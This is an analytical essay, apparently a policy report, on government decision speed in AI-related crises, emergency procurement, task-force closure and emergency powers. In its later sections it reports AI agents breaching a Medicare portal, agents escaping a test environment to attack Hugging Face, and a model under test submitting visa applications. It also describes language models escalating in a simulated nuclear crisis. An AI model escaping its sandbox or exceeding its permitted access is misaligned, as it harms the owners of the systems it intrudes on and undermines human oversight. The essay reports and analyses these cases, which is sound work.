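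A shorter cycle does not by itself increase decision bandwidth. Suppose ministers settle six questions in a one-hour meeting each day. With a 2.5-hour cycle, they could meet five times in 12.5 hours and settle 30 questions, but they would spend five hours in meetings. If they can spare only one hour, they will still settle six questions, though with fresher information.

To save more time, a government has to change the human steps. Departments could submit written positions, and an AI system could list the points where they disagree, so that meetings deal only with those. If this cut the officials' meeting and the ministers' meeting from an hour each to 30 minutes, the 2.5-hour cycle would fall to 1.5 hours. Ministers could also let officials decide more questions, which saves time with or without AI. Other steps would change little. In 2010, for example, a summary of existing papers could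 not have replaced the test flights through volcanic ash.

Some events move too fast even for a 1.5-hour cycle. On 27 November 2026, hackers attacked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and some of its online services went offline as a precaution. According to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the hackers had used AI tools. He credited the response to a "well-rehearsed plan".

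A government could decide whether to let software take such a precaution alone by comparing costs, as it would when delegating to an official. Suppose an intruder causes £2 million of damage an hour, and the official on call needs 30 minutes to respond. If half of all alarms are real, waiting costs an average of £500,000 per alarm. If an unnecessary shutdown costs £200,000, acting automatically costs an average of £100,000 per alarm. The system should therefore shut the service down and wake the official, who can reverse the decision. It should not be allowed to stop pension payments alone, because a mistake may leave people unable to buy food before anyone notices it.

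### When officials trust the machine too much

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's output is useful only if that person checks it. In the business department's pilot, 22% of participants who kept diaries had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact, and 43% had not. The evaluators could not tell whether the second group had seen fewer errors or missed them. Users checked output inconsistently, and some said they checked less thoroughly when they did not plan to share it.

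Suppose one in ten AI-written summaries contains an error that would change the decision. An official who checks each summary against its sources catches 80% of these errors, and one who skims catches 20%. If ministers receive 30 summaries a day, the official who checks sources misses 0.6 errors a day on average, and the one who skims misses 2.4. A crisis team is likely to skim more as it gets tired, which is also when the tool seems most useful.

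Officials can also trust an AI system too little and do worse work by refusing its help. In the observed tasks, people without Copilot wrote less accurate report summaries. A manager needs to know which tasks the system does well and how often her staff catch its mistakes. She can test her staff in an exercise by planting ten errors in the system's drafts and counting how many reach the final papers.

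Over a longer period, officials may lose the knowledge they need to check an AI system's work. LSE's *Efficiency Gain, or Capability Loss?*, a reflection by public policy students, argues that AI most easily takes over the tasks through which professionals learn judgement. Participants in the Australian trial had a similar worry. This is still a prediction, since a trial lasting a few months can't show what happens to a junior official over ten years. A ministry can reduce the risk by having trainees draft some papers themselves before they see the AI's version.

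### Language models in simulated crises

An official can correct a false statement in a draft more easily than notice a missing option. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating, and they occasionally launched strategic nuclear attacks. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Even under acute pressure, the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal.

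These results do not show what a model would advise a real minister. The models were role-playing in a game with no real victims, different instructions might have changed their choices, and companies have since released newer models. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

The absence of concessions is still worrying. President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. A drafting tool that behaved like the models in the simulation might have left that option off his list. As a precaution, officials could write their own list of options, including at least one concession, before they read the machine's.

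Suppliers update their models often, so a ministry should repeat its tests with each new version. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is a standard set of tests for leading models that covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. A government could use its past exercises to write a similar set for floods or epidemics.

### When several AI agents are better than one

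An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. Twenty agents can each summarize five of a hundred reports while another combines the summaries. As with human teams, this works best when the parts of the task don't depend on each other. If five agents work in a chain and each passes on everything important 95% of the time, the losses multiply as they do in contact tracing, and the final version is complete in only about 77% of cases. A single agent that can take in the whole problem may then do better, even if it takes longer.

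Several agents can also answer the same question and vote. Suppose each is right 80% of the time.

| How the errors are linked | How often a majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% |
| One question in ten misleads all three, other errors are independent | 87% |
| All three always make the same errors | 80% |

Three copies of one model are probably closer to the bottom row than three people are. People in the experiments on complex tasks could bring different knowledge and notice each other's mistakes, whereas copies of a model have had the same training. Models from different companies may share fewer errors, though they have learned from much of the same text.

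Before paying for a team of AI agents, a ministry could test the team and a single agent on past questions with known answers, giving each the same total computing time. Otherwise the team might do better only because it did more work. The ministry should also count the minutes officials spend reading the results, since a team that produces 20 reports instead of one gives them more to read.

### Who answers for the decision

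The main argument for building these tools early is that much of the work is separate from the model. A ministry has to arrange access to records, settle security rules, train staff and find out where the system fails. In the business department's pilot, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it. If a ministry starts in the first week of a crisis, its surge staff will have to learn the tool while they are still learning about the crisis.

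British departments are not equally ready to use AI. *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*, from the civil service union FDA, describes an inconsistent rollout. In the union's survey of 2,067 civil servants, 29% said their employers had consulted them about AI at work. Managers need to consult staff because the people who do the work know which shortcuts are dangerous.

If a ministry buys an AI model early, a better one may arrive within months. The ministry can limit the waste by investing first in what any model would need, such as good records, access rules and test questions. It can then change models without redoing that work.

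A government that builds an AI tool early still has to settle what the tool may decide. *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026) explains that, under the Carltona principle, British law does not distinguish between the decisions of officials and those of ministers. Officials can therefore make huge numbers of decisions in the minister's name. An AI system is not an official, so a government that wanted it to decide alone would need to be sure of the legal basis.

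Governments also have reasons to keep some choices with people even if a machine would predict the results better. Deciding which of two towns to flood to save a city is partly a judgement about who should bear a loss. If a minister decides, the residents can have the minister questioned in parliament, challenge the decision in court and vote against the government. An AI system can produce an explanation of its choice, but nobody can dismiss it or hold it responsible in the same way.

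The opposite argument is that insisting on human decisions leads to deaths when people are slow, and may achieve little. An official who must approve 300 recommendations an hour has 12 seconds for each, so she is formally accountable for decisions she has not really made. It would be more honest for her to approve a rule, let the system apply it, inspect a sample of the results and keep the power to stop the system.

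10 Downing Street's December 2026 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, sets out Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Control could mean approving every action, or setting limits and being able to intervene. The second approach can work for frequent decisions that are easy to reverse, such as taking a website offline. For the use of force, mass evacuation or rationing medical care, an accountable person should personally make the decision and have enough time to understand it. If there is no time, ministers should settle the rule in advance.

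### Depending on the companies involved

In an AI crisis, a government may need help from the companies whose products caused it. The day after the attack on the work and pensions department, Burnham called the head of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind and asked what they were seeing in their own research. No company had been blamed for the attack, but the calls show that private companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic was also the government's partner on the assistant for job seekers, so the same company could be a supplier, a source of evidence and the subject of an order to shut a model down.

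The government has some expertise of its own. The AI Security Institute briefed Burnham by letter that weekend. He is also setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott, who ran the original AI task force, now leads a new one in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. These people can question a company's account, but they may still need the company's data to check what it says.

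A tool can also fail during the crisis in which it is needed. Vanguard lists Microsoft among the organisations whose online systems had failed in the weeks before the attack. A crisis centre that depended on Copilot could lose its summaries and drafts during such a failure, and its 2.5-hour cycle would go back to seven hours, or longer if staff had forgotten how to work without Copilot.

A second supplier protects against one company's failure, but not against a fault that both suppliers' models share or an attack on the network. Some of the tools promised for security teams are meant to run offline or inside secured networks, which would help in a network attack. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* reports that Anthropic's engineers will pass on their skills so that officials can maintain the job seekers' assistant themselves. Officials could then fix the software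 around the model, but they would still depend on Anthropic for the model itself.

A government can write some protection into its contracts, including notice before a model changes, copies of its own data, and continued service during a dispute. It should not use a company's model to summarise evidence about that company. The crisis centre can run an exercise at least once a year in which it switches off its AI systems halfway through and records how long the next decision takes.

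## Keeping temporary bodies accountable and closing them

Task forces and emergency purchasing teams gain much of their speed by skipping steps that normally protect the public. In Britain, an open competition for a public contract generally takes at least 40 to 65 days. In an extreme emergency, the law allows a direct award, in which officials choose a supplier without competition. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* on procurement (Hallett, 2026) found that the health department bought all its protective equipment through direct awards, in about 400 contracts.

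### What speed removes

| Step skipped | What it normally does | Risk of skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Shows what other suppliers would charge | Officials overpay, or the public suspects that they did |
| Consultation | Brings in people who know how a plan will work in practice | Staff receive equipment or rules they can't use |
| Parliamentary scrutiny | Makes ministers justify a power before they use it | Powers are vague or last too long |
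| Record-keeping | Lets others check who decided what, and why | Nobody can tell later whether the money was well spent |

In March 2020, for example, clinicians had no time to examine foreign ventilators before officials bought them. One hospital trust found its delivery of the first model "unusable as supplied". The health department withdrew that model within about a month and got back 70% of the price, losing about £1.2 million.

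### Five safeguards, in order of use

Suppose a government sets up a team to buy generators after an attack on the power grid. The government can add five safeguards without slowing the team much.

1. Before the team starts, write down what it may buy, how much it may spend, and who must approve anything larger. Agree with the finance ministry how quickly it will answer.
2. From the first day, record each decision as the team makes it, with the price, the reason, and the names of those who proposed and approved it. A shared database can then produce the public notice automatically.
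3. Within two weeks, have an auditor work alongside the team and check a sample of contracts before the government pays.
4. Give the team's authority an end date that only someone outside the team can extend.
5. Name the body that will take over, and bring one of its officials into the team early.

Britain's 2020 ventilator programme had a form of early audit. The Cabinet Office placed commercial specialists in the design projects, and Ministry of Defence analysts checked costs that companies wanted to reclaim. The government still wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts it did not use. Hallett thought the controls suited a programme in which some designs were expected to fail, while Albert Sanchez-Graells, the Inquiry's expert on emergency procurement, called the spending controls "extremely limited". Trying several designs at once, as with vaccines, meant some waste, so the write-off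 alone does not show that the controls were too weak.

### The priority route for protective equipment

The health department's purchasing team had much weaker safeguards. In its first weeks, it had only one or two people checking British companies' backgrounds, and they could complete about 20 checks a day. Over the whole buying effort, more than 15,000 suppliers offered protective equipment such as masks, gowns and gloves. Checking them all at that rate would have taken more than two years, so officials had to choose which offers to look at first.

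Many suppliers contacted ministers and MPs directly, and these "referrers" then kept asking officials for news. To manage them, officials created a separate route, first called the VIP Lane and later the High Priority Lane. It ran from March to May 2020 and worked as follows:

1. A minister, MP, senior official or other prominent person sent an offer to a dedicated mailbox.
2. A team of more experienced buyers aimed to contact the supplier within 24 hours, and judged the offer by less demanding criteria than the ordinary team used.
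3. A caseworker helped the supplier improve the offer and kept the referrer informed.
4. The offer then went through the same technical and financial checks as any other.

The head start mattered because officials generally treated offers more than two weeks old as no longer credible, so an offer in the ordinary queue could effectively be rejected before anyone dealt with it.

The next table uses figures from Hallett, some of them combined to give averages and totals.

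| | High Priority Lane | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers making offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 | 160 |
| Success rate | 13% | 1% |
| Contracts | 117 | 257 |
| Average value of a contract | £36 million | £17 million |
| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality problem | 21 | 19 |

Suppliers in the lane were about 12 times as likely to win a contract as those outside it. This does not prove favouritism, because referrers might have picked better suppliers. Several officials who worked on the purchases told the Inquiry that the lane's offers were larger and more credible. But nearly two-thirds of the referrers who gave evidence on this had not checked the suppliers they recommended.

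The purchases give only limited support to the officials' view. The lane relied more on intermediaries, who add their own profit to the price. The records are incomplete, but even if every lane contract with missing data had been with a manufacturer, manufacturers' share in the lane would rise only to about 20%. Average prices were also higher in the lane, perhaps partly because officials accepted its offers earlier, when the market was at its worst.

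The evidence does not clearly show that quality was worse in the lane. About 18% of the lane's contracts had a confirmed quality problem, compared with 7% of the others. But the lane's contracts were twice as large, so each was more likely to include a faulty batch. For every £1 billion spent, about five contracts had problems in the lane and just over four outside it.

The lane also took staff away from other offers. At its height, the purchasing team had about 508 officials, and 38 of them (7%) worked on the lane, which handled less than 3% of the suppliers. According to an internal update in April 2020, VIP cases were "obstructing progress of more viable opportunities".

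One supplier's experience shows how a connection could help. David Meller, who owned a fashion company, emailed the office of his friend Michael Gove, a Cabinet Office minister, on 19 March 2020 to offer equipment. When officials had not replied a week later, he spoke to Gove and another minister about the delay. Officials wrote that he had "Michael Gove's ear". His company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove told the Inquiry that he had no influence on the awards. Hallett found no evidence of cronyism or corruption in any final decision to award or reject a contract, but she did find that the lane gave some suppliers an unfair advantage earlier in the process.

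In 2022 the High Court ruled the lane unlawful because officials had not treated offers equally. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) attributes the lane's creation to "a fundamental lack of readiness rather than ill-intention".

### Missing records and late checks

The law required departments to publish a notice within 30 days of awarding a contract. The health department missed this deadline for 504 of 535 contracts for protective equipment, or 94%. Auditors also found that Scotland's health service published 59 of 74 notices late, and Audit Wales found late notices for nine of the 16 Welsh contracts it sampled. Northern Ireland missed the deadline for only seven of 48 contracts, which suggests that prompt publication was possible, at least for a small number.

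Even basic facts about the lane, such as how many companies got contracts through it, took years to establish. In October 2025 a ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), added a company missing from earlier lists, bringing the total to 52. Hallett gives 54. If the team had recorded the source of each offer from the first day, anyone could have counted the companies quickly.

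Officials had written spending limits but could not apply them consistently. The Treasury told the health department to try to pay no more than 25% above the average price at the time. Two finance officials had to approve almost every contract under £100 million, often several a day, and their price data did not always match the goods on offer. In December 2020 and January 2021, the department asked the Treasury to approve spending it had already made, including £13 billion on protective equipment. The Treasury refused, but it was too late to stop the purchases.

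The department's anti-fraud unit had ten officials, and there was no effective anti-fraud strategy until June 2020, when supplies had already stabilised. The department estimates that it lost £256 million to fraud, of which it had recovered about £63 million by December 2024. The Inquiry has withheld its findings on one supplier, PPE Medpro, which has been under criminal investigation since 2021, according to LBC. Two people linked to the company deny wrongdoing.

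The UK government wrote off £9.9 billion of protective equipment that it never used. This seems to have happened mainly because nobody knew what hospitals already had, so buyers assumed that they had no stock and ordered accordingly. Fraud accounted for less than 3% of the write-off. The lane's contracts were worth £4.2 billion in total, so they could account for at most 42% of it, even if all their goods had gone to waste. Better stock records would therefore probably have saved far more money than a fairer way of sorting offers, though they would not have made the lane lawful.

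### The government's defence

Ministers and officials argued that supplies were needed at once and that normal procedures would have cost lives. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said his approach was to "deal with any legal headaches later". The Independent's *Criticism of PPE contract system ‘wholly naive’, Hancock tells Covid inquiry* reports his warning that the Inquiry's questions could affect how people respond to future crises. His concern is reasonable, because officials who expect blame for every fast decision will make fewer of them.

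Hallett accepts much of this defence. She thinks it was better to buy too much equipment than too little, and that officials had to prioritise some offers. But the need for speed justifies direct awards more than it justifies the lane. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland bought equipment without such a lane, although they had far fewer offers to sort, and Sanchez-Graells found no equivalent in any other country. Officials could have used the online form to ask suppliers whether they were manufacturers, what they could deliver and by when. Officials could then have started by calling the manufacturers who could deliver a scarce item within two weeks, whoever had introduced them.

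The need for speed is also a weaker excuse for secrecy, because publishing a notice after signing a contract does not delay delivery. The notices took a lot of manual work, but the 535 contracts came to only two or three a day, and a few extra clerks would have cost little compared with £8.6 billion of contracts.

Hallett recommends that officials use no priority lane in future and judge all offers by objective criteria. She also wants software to collect contract details automatically, and health and finance ministries to agree before the next pandemic on how to approve emergency spending. Since February 2025, new rules in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have required a notice before a direct award as well as after it. The rules also require a central digital platform, but Scotland already had one in 2020 and still published late.

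### Closing Operation Warp Speed's successor

Once an emergency body has done its main job, another organisation has to take over its remaining work. Operation Warp Speed, which helped get Covid-19 vaccines to Americans within a year, became the Countermeasures Acceleration Group in April 2021. That month the US health and defence departments agreed to dissolve the group by 31 December and transfer its work to the health department. They met the deadline, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19* (2022).

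The closure had several good features. The departments set the date eight months ahead and wrote a transition plan with milestones. By May 2021, defence officials had also begun writing down what they had learned, while the people with that knowledge were still there. By September the government had bought enough vaccine to protect 373 million people, so the group had largely achieved its original goal.

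GAO nevertheless found three gaps. The health department had assessed the skills of its workforce but had no strategy for meeting its staffing needs. It had no schedule meeting accepted standards for the remaining vaccine work, which made delays harder to foresee. And the official review of lessons left out the companies that had developed and made the vaccines. GAO made five recommendations. The health department rejected the one on staffing, and GAO revised it but still considered it valid.

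These gaps were more dangerous because the group closed just as the Omicron variant was causing a sharp rise in cases. A fixed date ensures that a body closes, but its successor will be ready only if it starts hiring long before then. US federal agencies take an average of 101 days to hire someone. At that pace, the health department would have had to advertise by about 21 September to have new people at work on 31 December.

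A government can keep the closing date but test the successor two months beforehand. If the successor lacks people for an essential task, the temporary body can lend it a few named staff for three months and close everything else on time. GAO suggested a similar arrangement, in which the defence department would formally continue its support until the health department had solved its staffing problem.

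### Scrutiny of emergency powers

Emergency powers need an end date too, because they affect people who never deal with the body that uses them. In Britain, ministers usually make emergency rules as regulations under an existing Act. Under the "draft affirmative" procedure, Parliament approves the regulations before they take effect. Under the "made affirmative" procedure, ministers put them into force first and Parliament votes later.

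The Inquiry recommended making the draft procedure standard for wide-ranging powers under public health law. Ministers could depart from it only if clear criteria were met. Regulations made by the faster procedure would typically expire within two months, and ministers would have to report to Parliament every two months on how they had used their powers.

The UK Government agreed that Parliament should have appropriate oversight and said that expiry dates and reporting duties could be useful, but it did not commit to any of the specific rules. It argued that the government of the day should choose the procedure case by case because emergencies differ.

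This argument has some merit. If infections double every week, waiting three days for a vote means about 35% more infections when the rules take effect. But the Inquiry's proposal allows for urgent cases, and an expiry date does not delay the first order. If a power lasted two years and had to be renewed every two months, Parliament would get 11 chances to end it. Leaving the choice to the government of the day lets ministers who want a power decide how closely Parliament examines it.

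Scrutiny can also make rules clearer, because ministers who have to explain a rule to Parliament are more likely to notice that it is unclear. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that confusion between official advice and binding law had in some cases made enforcement "practically impossible or legally uncertain".

### Do repeated emergencies concentrate power?

Some people worry that the executive accumulates power with each emergency. Ministers gain new powers while parliament is willing to grant them, officials get used to having them, and the next emergency adds more. This could happen even if most of the powers expired. If each emergency brought 20 new powers and 90% of them lapsed, ten emergencies would still leave the executive with 20 extra powers, unless parliament later repealed some.

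Some temporary powers end on schedule, and others last for many years. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired after two years, as the Act had specified, but Britain's wartime identity cards lasted until 1952. An expiry date is a weak safeguard if the person who holds the power can also extend it. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades.

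These examples do not show how often emergency powers persist, because people remember the ones that stayed. A fair count would start with every power a government took in an emergency and check which were still in force five years later. It would also have to separate powers that ministers kept for convenience from those that parliament made permanent because they were useful.

An emergency does not always concentrate power. During the pandemic, the UK Cabinet was often sidelined but the Welsh Cabinet remained fully involved, so leaders and rules seem to matter as well as the emergency itself. The concern that power builds up over repeated emergencies is a good reason to require a vote for every extension, even though the evidence is too thin to say how fast this happens.

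### When to close, continue or make permanent

COBR should normally close within three to four weeks, but a task force may need a year or more. At each end date, whoever is responsible for the decision has three options.

| Choice | When it fits | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Close | The goal has been met or is out of reach, or an ordinary department can now decide almost as fast | Give every contract, file and unfinished decision to a named person |
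| Continue | Delay would still do serious harm, and no ordinary department is ready | Set a new end date and restore every safeguard there is now time for |
| Make permanent | The same kind of decision will keep arriving for years | Give the body a legal basis, a regular budget and the normal rules on purchasing and scrutiny |

The body's leader should give evidence but not decide whether it closes, since she may want to keep her staff and authority. Whether the body still needs each special power is a separate question. Suppose a team spends £100 million a month and competition would lower its prices by 10%. Direct awards cost it an extra £10 million a month. That would have been worth paying in April 2020, when hospitals were running short of gowns. By June supplies had stabilised and a 50-day competition would have done much less harm, so the team could have lost its power to skip competition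 and gone on buying equipment.

If the government is unsure whether an ordinary department is ready to take over a temporary body's work, it can give the department one in five of the body's new cases for a month. If the department decides them about as quickly and as well as the body does, the government can close the body. If cases pile up, the government can check the log to see whether the department lacks staff, information or authority, and fix that before the body's next end date.

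## Whether government capacity can grow as fast as AI-driven demands

An ordinary department can usually take over a temporary body's work because the emergency has eased. If AI keeps causing new emergencies, there may be no quiet period for this handover, and a government would have to add capacity while using all it has. Whether it could keep up depends on how long each method of adding capacity takes to work and how fast the demands grow.

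### How long each method takes

| Method | Time taken | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis centre | 7 hours | Ministers meet, on COBR's daily timetable |
| War cabinet | 2 days | Lloyd George's group held its first meeting |
| Existing plan | 4 weeks | The Federal Reserve's relaunched facility opened |
| Outside experts | 6 weeks to 7 months | HealthCare.gov worked for most users; an experimental radar detected buildings |
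| Task force | 7 months | The first Americans received an authorised vaccine |
| Delegation on a large scale | About 2 years | McChrystal's task force went from 18 raids a month to about 300 |
| Full mobilisation | Nearly 4 years | The United States had an office that could settle disputes between its war agencies |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since a first meeting is a much smaller achievement than a vaccine. Still, the quickest methods mostly rearrange people who already work for the government, and a government can use each method about once. A prime minister who has cut the deciding group from 23 ministers to five can't repeat the gain next year. Training officials to decide alone, hiring specialists and building new agencies can keep adding capacity, but they take months or years.

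### Why demands might outrun institutions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the best-known case that governments will fall behind. The argument has four premises.

The first premise is that AI will greatly accelerate research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or roughly 50% in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do is growing at least 25-fold a year, because models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Once AI systems do as much research as people, total research effort will grow nearly as fast as AI research effort.

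In their model, making a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. To be cautious, they raise the requirement to 10,000 times, since some physical experiments can't be sped up. Even in their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

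That leaves a margin of a thousand, so modest errors in the growth rates would not change the conclusion. The assumption that AI systems can replace human researchers at all is more doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely by 2045, so even if they are right, the fast decade could begin in 2027 or in the 2040s.

The second premise is that faster research brings hard decisions sooner. Governments might have to deal with new weapons, attempts to seize power with AI, the legal status of digital minds and claims to resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse convey the pace by imagining the past century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different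 and filled with far more risks".

This example is a little misleading, because warships and diplomats would not move ten times faster just because laboratories did. Crises might instead last as long as they do now but happen more often. In the earlier example of six crises a year that each keep COBR active for four weeks, a new crisis has a 37% chance of overlapping with another. With 60 a year, the chance is 99%, and nearly five would be running at once on average. But ten times as much research would not necessarily require ten times as many decisions. Inventions of the past century have varied widely in how much attention they needed from ministers, from hardly any to the 80 years spent on nuclear weapons.

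The third premise is that institutions will not speed up as much as technological change. People still need time to read, talk and learn, and many political institutions work to a fixed calendar. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with a century of normal technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. This also limits how much AI tools can speed up government, since faster drafting does not shorten discussion and approval.

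The last premise is that governments can't leave every hard question until better AI systems can answer it. Some problems will arrive before those systems do, and some solutions may be possible only before then. For example, an agreement to share power may be easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with most of it. The premise is easy to accept because it requires only that a few important decisions can't wait.

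### How fast AI is improving

One common measure of AI capability is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a system can complete. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. METR, a research organisation that runs these tests, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of half the time.

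These estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and newer models have made the measure less useful. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to test the best systems properly. Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines many tests into one index. It found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years, a fast but steady pace.

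AI capability indexes don't measure demands on government. A model's score can double without raising any questions for ministers. New demands can also arise without any gain in capability, for example when an agent breaks into a ministry's computers because someone forgot to restrict it. A government could measure demand better by using its own decision log to count the AI-related questions that reach ministers each quarter and how many remain undecided at the end of it. A rise from four questions to eight could be chance, so a trend would take several quarters to see.

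### When load overtakes capacity

Suppose the decisions arriving each month, or the load, start at half of what a government can handle. Its capacity doubles every 24 months, and the load doubles every d months. If d is less than 24, load overtakes capacity after

1 / (1/d − 1/24) months.

| Load doubles every | Load overtakes capacity after |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.8 months |
| 7 months | 9.9 months |
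| 12 months | 24 months |
| 24 months or longer | Never |

In the third row, the load starts at half of capacity. After two years it has quadrupled while capacity has doubled, so the two are equal. Delays get serious somewhat before that point. If the load doubles every four months, it reaches 95% of capacity after 4.4 months, and in the queueing model a decision then spends 95% of its time waiting.

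The four-month figure comes from the growth of task lengths in AI tests, so the first row assumes that demands grow equally fast, which nobody has established. The 24-month figure is also an assumption, and probably a generous one. The number of McChrystal's raids doubled about every six months, but raids were one type of decision in one organisation. There seems to be no good example of a whole government doubling its decision bandwidth in two years.

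The growth rate also determines which methods can help in time. A government with 4.8 months could open a crisis centre, form a smaller cabinet and bring in some outside experts. Ordinary hiring takes about 100 days, which is most of that period, and a task force as fast as Operation Warp Speed would deliver two months too late. A government with 24 months would have time for almost everything except full mobilisation. A government that does not know which case it is in should therefore start the slow methods first.

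### Two breaches in 2026

Two breaches by OpenAI's agents are a small test of how quickly governments act. In June an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July other agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
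|---|---|---|
| Breach | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | By 12 August | 20 July |
| First notice from anyone | 10 September, OpenAI's email to the agency | 16 July, public statement by Hugging Face |
| First public step by officials or legislators | 24 September, prime minister announces a taskforce | About 11 September, Senate investigation |
| Wider response | AI safety law planned for 2027 | Voluntary accord signed 29 September |

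Most of the Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The July dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack, and Axios reported the Senate investigation.

Australia publicly announced the breach 97 days after it happened, and the government had not known about it for the first 83. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of training and test runs. It took up to 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays press reports, the company said it had waited to report the incident until it could tell the agencies everything, and conceded that it should have shared its early results.

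The remaining 14 days passed inside the government. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, so nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, told the national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing.

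More capacity at the top would have saved little time, because no question was waiting for a minister until the last few days. A standing rule to send any report of an AI agent on a government server directly to the cyber centre's duty officer would have saved more, at almost no cost. Detecting the intruder in June would have saved the most. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intruder, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

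In the Hugging Face case, the victim went public within five days of the start of the attack, but the official response was slower. The Senate investigation came about two months after the attack and the accord 80 days after it. Officials probably did more than these dates show, because some of their work was confidential. Axios reported, for example, that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

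Two incidents are too few to show a trend, and governments can move faster when the damage is obvious. Britain's prime minister called two AI companies the day after the November attack on the work and pensions department. But the late notice to Australia was not unusual. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

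### What the Super Intelligence Force has become

President Trump announced a new body to deal with AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton would lead it. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the role of the federal government, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

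The 120-day deadline for the report began on 15 October, when the force adopted its charter, so the report is due around 12 February 2027, seven months after the Hugging Face attack. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control over AI models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

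An incident had already interrupted this work. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the force's first "action". Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the force, is building a system for the companies to report breaches early.

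In November the task force discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks by AI systems without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Such leniency should bring in more reports, since people tend to hide what they expect to be punished for. It may also weaken the incentive to improve defences, so regulators would need some way to tell an overwhelmed company from a careless one.

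On 3 December the force agreed dates with the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

1. By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces how it will introduce internal controls.
2. By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls.
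3. By the same date, each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

If every company meets its deadlines, the standards will exist 204 days after the Hugging Face attack began. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. The task force therefore has no obvious remedy if a company is late.

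The force has some features of a good emergency task force, such as access to the president and a deadline for its report. But its leaders also run other large organisations, and public accounts of the force mention no budget of its own or power to give companies orders. By December it was mainly an advisory and coordinating body. The Advisory Commission that Roosevelt set up in 1940 had a similar weakness, and he replaced it within a year.

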